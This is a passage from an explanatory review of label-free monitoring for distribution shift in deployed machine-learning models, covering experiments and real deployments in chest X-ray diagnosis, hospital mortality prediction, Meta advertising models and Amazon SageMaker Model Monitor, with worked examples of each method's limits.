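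*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to avoid waiting for outcomes. It matches each new case with the most similar earlier cases, estimates how the change in the features has affected the loss, and uses Shapley values to divide that effect among the features. If blank anesthesia fields had made the predictions worse, the method might have identified the field before any durations were known. It could not have detected the faster ablations if only the durations had changed.

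## Controlled experiments: do alarms without outcomes track harm?

Researchers can test a monitor that works without outcomes by altering data whose outcomes they know, hiding those outcomes from the monitor, and comparing its alarms with the actual change in the model's performance. These experiments can show how often alarms coincide with harm when the inputs change, but no such monitor can detect a harmful change that leaves the inputs the same.

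### A change that cannot do harm

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) studied two public neural networks that look for signs of disease in chest X-rays. Other researchers had trained the networks on two US collections of images, and Badea and colleagues applied them to a third. They focused on five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

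Each network converts an image into 1,024 numbers, its internal representation. A final layer computes a score for each finding as a weighted sum of these numbers and converts the score into a probability. One monitor compared the representations, compressed to 64 numbers, between a reference window and a current window, and another compared the five scores. Both used maximum mean discrepancy on 200 images per window, with a 5 per cent threshold.

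The experiment included a control that changes the representation but not the outputs. Suppose the final layer receives two numbers, a and b, and computes the score 2a − b. Adding 1 to a and 2 to b leaves the score unchanged, because 2(a + 1) − (b + 2) = 2a − b. When the layer receives 1,024 numbers and produces few outputs, many such changes are possible. Badea and colleagues applied such a change, at three sizes, to 2,000 images in each network, and none of the 18 outputs changed by more than rounding error.

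The representation monitor raised an alarm for all six changes, and the score monitor for none. The distances these changes produced were between the 60th and 97th percentiles of those that ordinary image changes produced in the same network, so the changes were not unusually large.

Compression also made the representation monitor miss some changes. It raised no alarm in six tests where the researchers altered the representation only in ways that the 64 numbers don't capture. Those changes were harmless too, but the monitor could miss a harmful change for the same reason.

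### Thirty ways to degrade an X-ray

The main experiment altered the images themselves in ten ways, including changes to brightness, blur, rotation and a dark patch over the centre, each at three strengths. Across the 30 conditions and two networks, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97 per cent of cases and the score monitor in 52 per cent. On unaltered images, both had false-alarm rates between 3 and 7 per cent.

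These rates do not show which monitor is better, because some of the changes did almost no harm. The main measure of harm was the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the finding is present, 0 if absent). The researchers computed the score on the same 2,000 images before and after each change, so differences between patients could not affect the comparison.

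They then tested whether the size of a monitor's signal predicts the size of the harm. They fitted a line relating the two for nine kinds of change in one network, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind in the other network. The baseline was to guess that the tenth kind would do the average harm of the other nine, and this guess was off by 0.0148 on average. Predictions based on how far the average probabilities had moved were off by 0.0068. Those based on the representation were off by 0.0153 or 0.0164, depending on the measure of distance, so they were no better than the baseline.

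The ranking changed with the measure of performance. This table gives each signal's prediction error divided by the error of the guess, so values below 1 are better than guessing:

| Signal | Brier score | Calibration | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the average probabilities | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Discrepancy between probabilities | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Discrepancy between representations | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

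Calibration is good if, among patients given a 20 per cent probability, about 20 per cent have the finding. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. F1 depends on which patients score above a fixed threshold, and it penalises both missed findings and false positives.

The measures can disagree. For example, if a brighter image raises every patient's score by the same amount, the probabilities become too high and the Brier score may get worse, but the ranking and the AUC stay the same. Another change might alter the ranking without changing the average probability. The average probability also has a built-in advantage in predicting the Brier score, since both are calculated from the same probabilities.

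The discrepancy between probabilities beat the guess on all four measures in the table, though it was not the best predictor of any of them. It may therefore be a safer choice for a team that cares about more than one measure. Badea and colleagues tested significance only for the Brier score, where the results for this signal and two others based on outputs were significant. The results for the other measures are descriptive.

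Both networks fell short of the AUC of 75 that the study's protocol required, scoring 73.3 and 71.4. The protocol had no rule for what to do if both failed, so the researchers kept them, disclosed the decision and limited their claims to the behaviour of monitors. A weak model may respond to image changes differently from one that a hospital would use, which makes the table less reliable. The result of the control with unchanged outputs follows from algebra, so it does not depend on the models' quality.

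A follow-up used two networks of different designs, with AUCs of 76.5 and 77.2. The representation monitor again flagged all six harmless changes, and the score monitor flagged none. On the altered images, the representation monitor raised alarms in 57 of 60 cases and the score monitor in 36. This time the representation signals predicted the rise in the Brier score better than the guess did, with error ratios of 0.54 and 0.59, compared with 0.40 for the average probabilities. The results from the first pair of networks were therefore too pessimistic about the representation signals.

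The follow-up also showed that the score monitor can be more sensitive than the representation monitor. When the researchers raised all the scores by a constant, the score monitor detected the four largest of six changes, and the representation monitor detected none. These experiments used only changes made by software, but a study of chest X-rays from Ontario, covered in the next section, found a similar gap between alarms and performance in real data.

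### Explanations that stay the same

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested whether prediction attributions change when a model's performance falls. They trained random forests and boosted trees on data about reoffending, credit, crime rates and household spending, and on an artificial data set. They then added noise to the test cases, without retraining the models, in one of two ways:

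- **Gaussian noise** adds a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.
- **Uniform noise** multiplies a feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and then shifts it up or down.

For each model, they compared the features with the largest average attributions before and after adding the noise. The clearest failure was on the artificial data, which had 25,000 cases and 20 features. Gaussian noise cut the random forest's AUC from 94.7 to 84.6, but the five most important features stayed in the same order, so an engineer monitoring that list would have missed the decline.

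The other results are less clear. In the household spending data, Gaussian noise also left the random forest's top five features unchanged, but its AUC fell only from 87.00 to 86.99, so there was no harm to detect. In the crime data, uniform noise cut the random forest's AUC from 90.2 to 81.1. Unlike in the earlier large decline, the attributions also changed, and only one of the top three features stayed on the list.

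Zafar and colleagues also report a failure of fairness after altering the age and race features in the reoffending data. The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were wrongly predicted to, rose from 37.8 to 70.4 per cent in a protected group and from 10.2 to 36.2 per cent among other people. The gap between the groups grew by about 6.5 percentage points, while accuracy fell by about four points in each. Age was not among the top five features before or after the change, so the list of top features could not show that the model was using age differently.

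A simpler chart, showing how often the model predicted reoffending, would probably have revealed the problem without any outcome data. Accuracy fell so little and false positives rose so much that the model must have predicted reoffending far more often, including for many people who did reoffend. If half the protected group reoffended, the share of that group predicted to reoffend rose by about 28 percentage points.

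FMMO itself combines attributions with other monitors and calls for an audit if any of them raises an alarm. It called for one in all 22 combinations of data, noise and model, including the one where the AUC fell by 0.01. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test it on unchanged data, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

The paper also describes its drift detector in two incompatible ways. In the background section, the detector compresses the data and measures how well it can reconstruct them. In the results section, it is a classifier trained to distinguish reference cases from new ones. Since the charts plot a classifier's AUC, the experiments probably used the classifier.

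### Comparing whole distributions of attributions

A list of the top features discards most of the information in the attributions. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, keep more of it by computing the attributions for every reference case and every new case, then training a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their attributions alone. The better the classifier does, the more the model's use of its features has changed.

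Monitoring feature attributions removes one source of false alarms. If a model doesn't use a feature, that feature's attribution is always zero, however much its distribution changes. When Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature that had no influence on the outcome in artificial data, the feature's distribution changed clearly, but the attributions and predictions did not.

They also argue that monitoring attributions is more sensitive than monitoring inputs. In their main example, two features gradually become correlated while each keeps its own distribution, and the outcome depends on their product. The attribution monitor had a correlation of 0.99 with the strength of this change. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests of single features scored 0.01, as expected when no single feature's distribution changes. A simple monitor of the predictions scored 0.97, so attributions had little advantage over it.

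A classifier that used all the inputs together scored only 0.18, but it was a logistic regression, which separates groups by differences in their averages, and the averages had not changed. A more flexible classifier, such as a random forest, can detect a new correlation and might have done much better.

In a second experiment, they trained a model to predict the incomes of white Americans and then gradually added people from another ethnic group. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the inputs scored 0.99 and the attribution monitor scored 0.98, so the attribution monitor's advantage in sensitivity depends on the kind of shift.

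Both experiments measured how closely a monitor followed the size of a shift, not how much performance fell. The two can differ, as in one of the paper's examples, where the outcome is the sum of two features. One feature starts between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, and then they swap ranges. The attributions change, but a model that has learned to add the two features stays just as accurate.

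### Disagreement among plausible models

Some methods aim to raise an alarm only if a shift does harm. D3M, the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, relies on the fact that many slightly different models can fit the same training data. If these models give different predictions for new patients, the training data do not settle what the right prediction is. D3M has three steps:

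1. During training, the last layer of a neural network learns a range of plausible weights instead of a single set.
2. On cases held back from the training period, the software draws many plausible versions of the model and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main prediction. It repeats this on many random samples.
3. In use, it computes the same rate for each new batch and raises an alarm if the result is higher than, say, 95 per cent of the recorded rates.

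The method assumes no concept change. If a new treatment saves patients who would previously have died, all the plausible models may make the same wrong predictions.

Even without concept change, more disagreement need not mean more errors. The paper gives a condition under which it does: disagreement must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is a limit on how much the shift can change the probability of any event defined by the features, and ε is the model's error rate before the shift. But disagreement between two fixed models is an event defined by the features, so its probability can rise by at most κ. If κ is 0.10, disagreement can rise by no more than 10 percentage points, while the condition requires at least 20. No real shift can satisfy the condition, so the proof does not establish that an alarm means harm. The method may still work, but experiments would have to show that it does.

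In the first experiments, every shift was harmful and the permitted false-alarm rate was 10 per cent. With batches of 50 cases, D3M detected the shift in 69 per cent of tests on heart disease records from different hospitals, 74 per cent on everyday photographs and 99 per cent on tissue slides. An earlier disagreement method, Detectron, detected it in 82, 83 and 96 per cent of tests respectively, but it needs the training data and must adjust a model during monitoring. D3M's results were also noisy. With ten heart disease records per batch, its detection rate averaged 38 per cent, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs.

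A classifier that compared only the inputs detected 98 per cent of the heart disease shifts with 50 cases, far more than either of the other two methods. Tests that include only harmful shifts favour such a monitor because they never penalise alarms about harmless changes.

A test on hospital records did include harmless changes. The researchers trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to data from later half-years. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. The researchers then trained another model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data. As the share of older patients grew, performance fell substantially, and all the methods detected the shift. The evidence that D3M can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones therefore comes mostly from this one set of records.

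The paper also finds that D3M can fail if the plausible models could already disagree widely about the old patients, because a harmful shift may then not raise the maximum disagreement. The detection rate falls to about the false-alarm rate, and collecting more cases does not help. A more accurate original model makes this failure less likely, because fewer alternatives fit the training data as well as it does.

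### Predicting the errors

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), train a second model to predict a deployed model's error on each case. The second model only has to pick out cases where the error is likely to be large, not predict its exact size. They use data with known outcomes to choose a threshold for the predicted error, so that at most 20 per cent of the cases above it have small errors.

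Suppose the second model flags 15 per cent of cases in the reference data. Of all the cases, 12 per cent are flagged and have large errors, and 3 per cent are flagged by mistake. Later it flags 25 per cent. If mistaken flags still make up no more than 3 per cent of all cases, at least 22 per cent are now flagged and have large errors, up from 12 per cent. The monitor raises an alarm when this rise is too large to be due to chance. It uses running bounds like those of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which allow daily checks.

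Alarms without outcomes rely on the assumption that mistaken flags do not become more common. This assumption held only about half the time in the experiments, but when it failed, the share of mistaken flags usually rose by less than one percentage point.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on thousands of artificial shifts in data about house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They compared it with a simpler monitor that averages the predicted errors. The new method detected 83 per cent of harmful shifts, compared with 67 per cent for the simpler monitor. Of the new method's alarms, 11 per cent were false, compared with 41 per cent of the simpler monitor's. The second models predicted exact errors poorly, explaining at most about a quarter of the variation.

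This comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers judged each monitor against what it would have done with the true errors, so the same shift could count as harmful for one monitor and harmless for the other. They counted 2,971 shifts as harmful for the new method but only 1,218 for the simpler one.

In a test on census data, researchers trained a model in each US state on data from 2014 to predict who earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years. They used a common definition of harm, counting a shift as harmful if the model's error exceeded its error in the reference data. The new method detected 48 per cent of harmful shifts, and 2 per cent of its alarms were false. The simpler monitor detected 1 per cent of harmful shifts. An alarm from the new method was therefore good evidence of harm in these data, but the method missed more than half of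 the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm was weak evidence that a model was safe.

Badea and colleagues tried part of this method on their chest X-rays, where it predicted the rise in the Brier score no better than the guess. The researchers do not count this result against the method, because their second models explained only 6 and 8 per cent of the variation in errors and they did not reproduce the running test. The result still suggests that a hospital should check whether it can predict errors before relying on this monitor.

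### Borrowing outcomes from earlier cases

Explanatory Performance Estimation, a method from Decker and colleagues, divides an estimated change in the loss among the features. It gives each new case the outcome of an earlier one, matching them by optimal transport. Optimal transport pairs the old cases with the new ones so that the total of some measure of difference between them, usually the squared distance, is as small as possible.

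Suppose two earlier patients had temperatures of 37 and 39 degrees, and a thermometer that now reads two degrees too high records 39 and 41 for two new patients. Pairing each new patient with the nearest earlier one would match the new 39 with the earlier 39. Optimal transport instead matches the earlier 37 with the new 39 and the earlier 39 with the new 41, because the sum of squared differences is then 2² + 2² = 8. Matching 39 with 39 and 37 with 41 would give 0² + 4² = 16.

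If the earlier patient at 37 degrees went home and the one at 39 was admitted, the method assumes that the new patient at 39 goes home and the one at 41 is admitted. A model that admits anyone above 38 degrees admits both new patients, so it now appears to make one mistake. Restoring the original temperatures removes the mistake, so the Shapley calculation attributes the whole rise in the loss to temperature.

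This works if the shift changes the recorded features but not the outcomes. Decker and colleagues prove that, for a loss between 0 and 1, the estimate is off by at most 2ε if the probability of any outcome changes by at most ε for matched cases. But if the new patients really have higher fevers, their outcomes will probably differ from those of the patients they replaced, and the method will report a loss that may not exist.

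The researchers tested their method on pictures of digits and clothing, organ scans, and chest X-rays, to which they added defects such as fog, scratches and specks. They restored parts of each image and measured how closely the actual recovery matched the attributions. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.82 for their method, but never above 0.32 and usually close to zero for two simpler methods. One compares prediction attributions before and after the shift, and the other picks out features that have both drifted and influenced the prediction.

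A second test checked whether the attributions could guide a repair. The researchers removed the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest attributions from each image and retrained the model. This eliminated 80 per cent of the damage from the shift for clothing images, but only 4 per cent for chest X-rays. Removing the pixels selected by the simpler methods increased the damage on the X-rays. None of the defects changed the true content of the images, so these tests met the method's main assumption.

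### Replaying known faults

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show what happens when a method assumes the wrong kind of shift. Their model predicts which subscribers to a music service will leave. In one scenario, users really do become less active, which makes them more likely to leave. In another, a database error records zero activity for half of them, although their behaviour has not changed. The researchers estimated the model's F1 score without using the new outcomes, and these were the average errors on a scale from 0 to 1:

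| Cause of the shift | Assuming no change | Reweighting earlier users | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database error | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting gives more weight to earlier users who resemble the current ones. It assumes that a user with a given record is as likely to leave as before. That was nearly true when behaviour changed, but not after the database error, when many active users had records showing no activity. Optimal transport instead assumes that the records have changed and the outcomes have not. When both causes were present, assuming no change was more accurate than either method.

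Leest and colleagues propose to reproduce each cause separately on earlier data with known outcomes. If the logs show that the age field is now blank for 60 per cent of users, the software blanks it for 60 per cent of the earlier users and fills the gaps as the live system does. It then reweights those users to match the current population, using only features that the fault did not affect, runs the model on the altered records and compares the predictions with the known outcomes.

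Suppose the model's loss used to be 0.10 for new subscribers and 0.30 for long-standing ones, and new subscribers now make up 80 per cent of users. Without a fault, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14. If replaying the blank ages raises the loss for new subscribers to 0.15, the expected loss rises to 0.18. Repairing the age field should therefore lower the loss by 0.04.

Here the logs partly replace outcomes. Engineers must identify each fault and record enough to reproduce it. The earlier data must also include users like the current ones, and the relation between the features used for reweighting, the other features and the outcome must remain stable.

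The researchers planted missing values, stale data and changed codes in several real data sets. For missing values in the music data, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 13.5 percentage points when they assumed no change, 4.9 when they only reweighted the users, and 3.0 when they used the combined method. The combined method was usually the best, but for missing values in the loan data, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score.

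These experiments assumed that engineers had found every planted fault. In a further test with four faults at once, the estimates became less accurate as the researchers left more faults unidentified. The researchers did not test what happens when engineers misidentify a fault.

A simulation of twelve weeks at the music service shows how the method could help engineers choose what to repair. In week 6, a failed link to the user profiles affected many users, but fixing it would have improved the F1 score very little. Correcting the payment codes would have helped most. In week 9, the combined method identified the best repair, which was to correct the units for amounts of money. Without reweighting, the same repair appeared slightly harmful. By week 12, restoring out-of-date activity records would have lowered the F1 score, so returning a feature to its original state is not always an improvement.

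The method also missed the sharpest decline in the simulation, in week 8. This decline was already in the original data, so the planted faults had not caused it. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled from the week before, for reasons the researchers could not establish. Outcomes would have revealed the decline, but at this service they take 37 days to arrive.

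## Observation: models and monitors in use

Observational studies examine unplanned changes, such as the decline that the monitor missed in week 8 at the music service. Nobody can object that the researchers chose convenient faults, but somebody has to work out afterwards what went wrong, if anything did.

### Chest X-rays in the first wave of COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays, dated 2016 to 2020, from 78,542 patients of Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The researchers used a neural network to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They obtained the outcomes with software that extracts the same findings from radiologists' written reports.

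They compared the network's performance with three monitors that use maximum mean discrepancy and need no outcomes. The first compared the images, after another network had compressed each to 512 numbers. The second compared the 14 outputs, and the third combined the two.

To study the pandemic, they drew 500 images from each of two 30-day windows, with a 30-day gap between them, and moved the windows forward through the records. They lengthened the windows when too few patients came in to supply 500 images. The AUC, averaged over the findings, stayed about the same through the first wave. The combined monitor raised an alarm after a delay and also detected the end of the wave. Some delay is unavoidable with this design because a 30-day window must first fill with the new kind of patient.

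Cloudy patches in both lungs, a typical sign of COVID-19, became much more common from March 2020, while fewer people came to hospital for other reasons. Both changes were obvious to radiologists. The alarm had therefore detected a real change in the data, but the AUC did not indicate that the network had got worse.

That does not establish that the network still worked well, because the AUC does not measure whether its probabilities had become too high or too low. The list of 14 findings also predates COVID-19, so failing to recognise the new disease could not lower the network's score.

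### Planted changes in the mix of patients

Kore and colleagues also changed the patient mix themselves. They compared 4,000 images from the usual mix with 4,000 in which they had replaced some of the patients with patients from a single group. The combined monitor detected the change when they replaced 5 per cent with patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30 per cent when the group was inpatients or patients over 65.

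These percentages exaggerate the difference. Young adults normally made up 6 per cent of patients, so replacing 5 per cent of the images raised their share to nearly 11 per cent. Patients over 65 already made up 62 per cent, and many of the images replaced were theirs, so replacing 30 per cent raised their share only to about 73 per cent. The monitor thus detected a rise of about 5 percentage points in the share of young adults but needed a rise of about 11 points in the share of patients over 65.

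However, the monitors detected added inpatients, who made up 57 per cent of patients, better than added outpatients, who made up 19 per cent, so rarer groups are not always easier to detect. Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern and warn that such a monitor may protect some groups of patients less well than others.

The size of the windows also mattered. When the researchers added male patients, windows of 500 images never gave a significant result, while windows of 4,000 did once 40 per cent of the images had been replaced. The pandemic windows also held 500 images, so a small window can be enough to detect a drastic change. The data set contains about 130 usable images a day, so collecting 4,000 would take about a month, and a smaller hospital would need longer.

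When Kore and colleagues altered the mix of patients between two hospital sites, performance scores averaged over all the findings changed by less than 3 per cent, but the F1 scores for single diagnoses changed more. Averaging over diagnoses diluted the change, just as averaging over patients does. The researchers also found that monitoring many separate scores was noisy and tiring.

### The case for an alarm without lost performance

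Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift. Their results support this, but hospitals usually want to know the reverse, whether drift is a good proxy for poor performance. Average performance hardly changed in this study, so many of the alarms may have been false. Badea and colleagues later found a similar gap between alarms and harm in X-rays they had altered themselves.

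The argument for monitoring inputs is stronger when the outcomes are late, expensive or unreliable, and Kore and colleagues describe three such situations:

- **Outcomes arrive late or cost a lot.** An alarm can tell a hospital when to pay experts to label a new sample.
- **The hospital checks a fixed sample.** The sample may stop resembling the patients.
- **Software produces the outcomes.** The same change that affects the model may affect the software, so the measured performance may be wrong. Kore and colleagues' own outcomes carry this risk, because they came from software that reads reports.

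To illustrate the second situation, suppose a model is wrong for 8 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. Each month the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women, because that used to be the mix of its patients, and expects an error rate of 9.2 per cent. If women come to make up 90 per cent of patients, the true error rate rises to 18.8 per cent, but the sample still gives 9.2. An input monitor or a count of men and women would detect the new mix, and drawing the sample at random from current patients would avoid the problem.

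Kore and colleagues concede that safety does not require drift detection when outcomes are available promptly and without error, although detecting drift may help a hospital understand its patients. When outcomes are late or imperfect, an alarm is a reason to check the model's performance, so a false alarm wastes the effort of that check.

### Predicting deaths in Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that alarms and harm can coincide. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, they simulated deploying a model on records, dating from 2010 to August 2020, of 143,049 patients from general medical wards at seven hospitals in and around Toronto. Every 24 hours, the model used 91 features, including laboratory results, to estimate each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks. The monitor compared distributions of the model's predictions,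 so it did not have to wait two weeks for outcomes.

Changes in laboratory testing provided natural experiments. Two hospitals introduced a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, and the monitor detected no shift. Another hospital changed how many tests it ordered for BNP, a sign of heart failure, and for D-dimer, a sign of blood clots. The monitor detected both changes, and the model became less accurate for several groups of patients. Its AUC fell by 12 points for people with respiratory diseases. It fell by 26 points for people with nervous system diseases after the BNP change, and by 16 points for people with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change.

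The size of these falls is uncertain. Subasri and colleagues calculated their margins of error by training the model five times from different random starting points, which does not account for chance differences between patients. They also examined many diagnostic groups, some of them small.

Another of their comparisons shows how much the choice of harm measure matters. When they moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUC for younger patients rose by 7 points, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have considered the move an improvement. But the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 26 points for the same patients. This score depends heavily on how many of the patients flagged as high-risk actually die.

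The monitor detected no shift when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but it detected one in April 2020 when it used 14-day windows. Long windows can therefore dilute a change in the inputs, just as they dilute a rise in the loss.

Subasri and colleagues also found that using the alarms to decide when to update the model worked better than updating at fixed intervals. In the earlier comparison on 11 data streams, by contrast, regular retraining did best. They report that updating raised the AUC during the pandemic by 44 points over a model left unchanged. This is hard to believe, because the AUC cannot exceed 100, so the unchanged model would have averaged at most 56, barely better than guessing. The original model scored between 75 and 87 in the diagnostic groups they describe.

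### Counting runs and failures at the Mayo Clinic

Both of these studies replayed old data, whereas *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes live monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. The clinic developed the algorithms itself and runs them more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs or process images.

The clearest alarms came from counting how often each algorithm ran, because the weekly count fell to zero for two of them. The first, which traces nerve fibres in the brain, stopped receiving scans from the software after somebody changed the scans' description. The second, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped receiving images after a change to the clinic's computer systems. The clinic repaired the first and retired the second because it already had an alternative.

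Aggregate loss, input drift detection and loss attribution all need cases to examine, so none of them can detect a fault that keeps every case from reaching the model. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of such faults from radiologists who noticed missing results.

A third fault took longer to diagnose. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck crashed at a rising monthly rate for much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5 per cent because it included the earlier, better months. When the algorithm failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median time to finish a case was 44 minutes instead of 19.

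The specialists reported many of the failures, but each case looked different. At the annual review, the team compared the failures with the successes and found that most of the failures involved new CT scanners, whose images were often larger and had thinner slices than the software could handle. The clinic stopped sending such images to the algorithm while it developed a new model.

A crash or a missing result is easy to recognise without knowing the correct diagnosis. The clinic also tests whether image settings and patient characteristics have drifted, but Cook and colleagues do not report how often alarms from these tests indicated a real problem.

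### Tracing faults in Meta's advertising models

Prediction attribution has also been used outside hospitals. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta for models that predict whether a user will respond to an advertisement. Hundreds of data pipelines supply these models, which can have thousands of features and keep learning from new responses.

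In such a system, a fault in one feature can distort what the model learns about other features. If the fault makes the model overestimate how many people will respond to an advertisement, Meta shows the advertisement more often, and most users ignore it. The model then trains on these cases and can learn a false relation between the response and features that were correct.

Outcomes arrive quickly in advertising, so Meta detects problems from overall performance. It divides the number of responses that a model predicted by the number that occurred, and investigates if the ratio is far from 1. Attribution then helps engineers find the cause:

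1. The software takes 10,000 cases from the period with the anomaly and 10,000 from an earlier period, preferably the same hour on the previous day.
2. In each case, it replaces one feature at a time with a fixed default value and records how much the prediction changes on a logarithmic scale.
3. It calculates a feature's importance by taking the median size of the non-zero changes and multiplying it by the share of cases in which there was a change.
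4. It ranks the features by how much their importance differs between the two periods, and shows the top 30 to an expert.

For example, a feature that affects 40 per cent of predictions, with a median change of 0.5, has an importance of 0.2. If a broken pipeline always leaves the feature blank, the software treats it as already having its default value, so its importance falls to zero. This may move it up the list of suspect features. The method doesn't require outcomes, but it takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 features, the two samples require about 20 million predictions.

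Vishnampet and colleagues compared this method with a less computationally demanding one that ranks features by how much their correlation with the prediction has changed. They used 11 cases of corrupted features, ten simulated and one based on a real fault. Attribution put 68 per cent of the corrupted features in the top 30, compared with 35 per cent for correlation. It found at least one corrupted feature in every case, while correlation did so in five of the ten cases where it could be applied. With 1,000 features, a random list of 30 would include any given feature 3 per cent of the time.

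Correlation did better in one case, where three randomly chosen features were blank in half the records. It found all three, and attribution found one. Attribution mostly missed unimportant features that failed together with important ones. This matters less if the features all come from the same broken pipeline, because finding one leads the engineer to the others.

Three of the simulated faults changed the average prediction by less than 0.3 per cent, yet attribution still listed the corrupted feature. The list always contains 30 features, even when nothing is wrong, so this does not show that attribution would have raised a useful alarm.

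In the case based on a real fault, encoding errors in two features lowered the average prediction by 8.8 per cent. The importance of both features rose more than a hundredfold, and they ranked first and second on the list. The engineers later changed the model so that extreme values in such features would have less effect.

Meta also tried using changes in importance as a continuous alarm. Real changes in users' behaviour also affect importance, so many alarms did not come from corrupted features. Vishnampet and colleagues report low precision but give no figure. They still found it useful to calculate the importances continuously, because engineers have them ready when overall performance triggers an investigation.

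### Amazon's attribution alarm

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched SageMaker Model Monitor in December 2019 to compare a model's inputs with its training data. A year later, it added alarms for changes in bias and in how much each feature contributes to predictions. The service can also compare predictions with outcomes if customers supply the outcomes.

The attribution alarm compares the order of the features in the training data with their order in live data. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives these attributions for an imaginary college admissions model:

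| Feature | Training | Live |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The software lists the features in their live order and multiplies each one's training attribution by a weight of 1/log₂(i + 1), where i is its position. The first three weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.5. It adds up the results and divides by the sum for the original order:

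- live order: 0.05 + 0.63 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.715
- original order: 0.70 + 0.63 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.04

The score is 0.715/1.04, or 0.69. An unchanged order gives 1, and the software raises an alarm below 0.90.

This score can miss large changes. It would be 0.93 if only the SAT score and the grade average swapped places, so there would be no alarm even though a different feature had become the most important. The score also depends only on the order of the live attributions, not their sizes. If they became 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19, the score would still be 1, although class rank would now matter almost as much as the SAT score.

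The paper *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* tests the service's bias alarm and its effect on computing resources, but not how often the attribution alarm is right. Its examples of useful alarms involve other monitors. In one, a check of the inputs detected missing values after a lender made the age field optional. In another, a comparison with outcomes revealed that a model trained when interest rates were higher rejected too many loans after rates fell.

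AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS plans no new features. It has not given a technical reason, so the closure is not evidence that attribution monitoring failed.

AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source replacements. By default, one raises an alarm only if more than 30 per cent of the features drift. For the surgery model with 2,185 features, that would be at least 656, so a blank anesthesia field would not trigger it. Another has a default threshold of 5 per cent but also lets the user name critical features that trigger an alarm on their own. AWS says the replacements support attribution monitoring, but its instructions cover only data quality, performance and bias.

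### When nobody knows which alarms were right

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform that doesn't need outcome data. They simulated using two commercial chest X-ray tools on past images from two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in Britain. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

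At one trust, the platform flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual, and most of these had real problems, such as a badly positioned patient. But the researchers derived the threshold from the same images, setting it slightly above their 90th percentile. A threshold set this way would flag a little under a tenth of almost any collection, so the number of flagged images does not show whether image quality had changed. The study also did not measure whether the tools made more mistakes on the flagged images.

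A second monitor checked whether each tool reported a finding more or less often than expected for the patients' age and sex. It raised alarms for three findings from one tool and one from the other. Each chart had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If each tool had reported 20 findings, with separate charts for increases and decreases, the 80 charts would have produced four false alarms on average. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the alarms may be due to chance.

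They also asked clinicians to accept or reject the tools' results in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, the estimated acceptance rate rose from about 70 to just over 80 per cent. The clinicians may have begun to trust the tools too much, or they may have learned when the tools were right. Luis and colleagues say they cannot tell which without knowing the correct diagnoses. They could not analyse the image and output alarms at this trust either, because the platform kept the raw data for only 30 days and they tried to extract the data too late.

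Investigating every alarm would show how many were right, but not how many faults the monitor missed. Suppose a hospital has alarms in 20 weeks of a year and finds a fault in five of them, so a quarter of the alarms were right. To estimate the missed faults, it must also check some of the 32 weeks without alarms. If it checks eight of these at random and finds a fault in one, there were probably about four faults in all 32, and the monitor caught roughly five faults out of nine. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on one discovered fault. The accounts from Mayo, Meta and Amazon do not include a check of periods without alarms.

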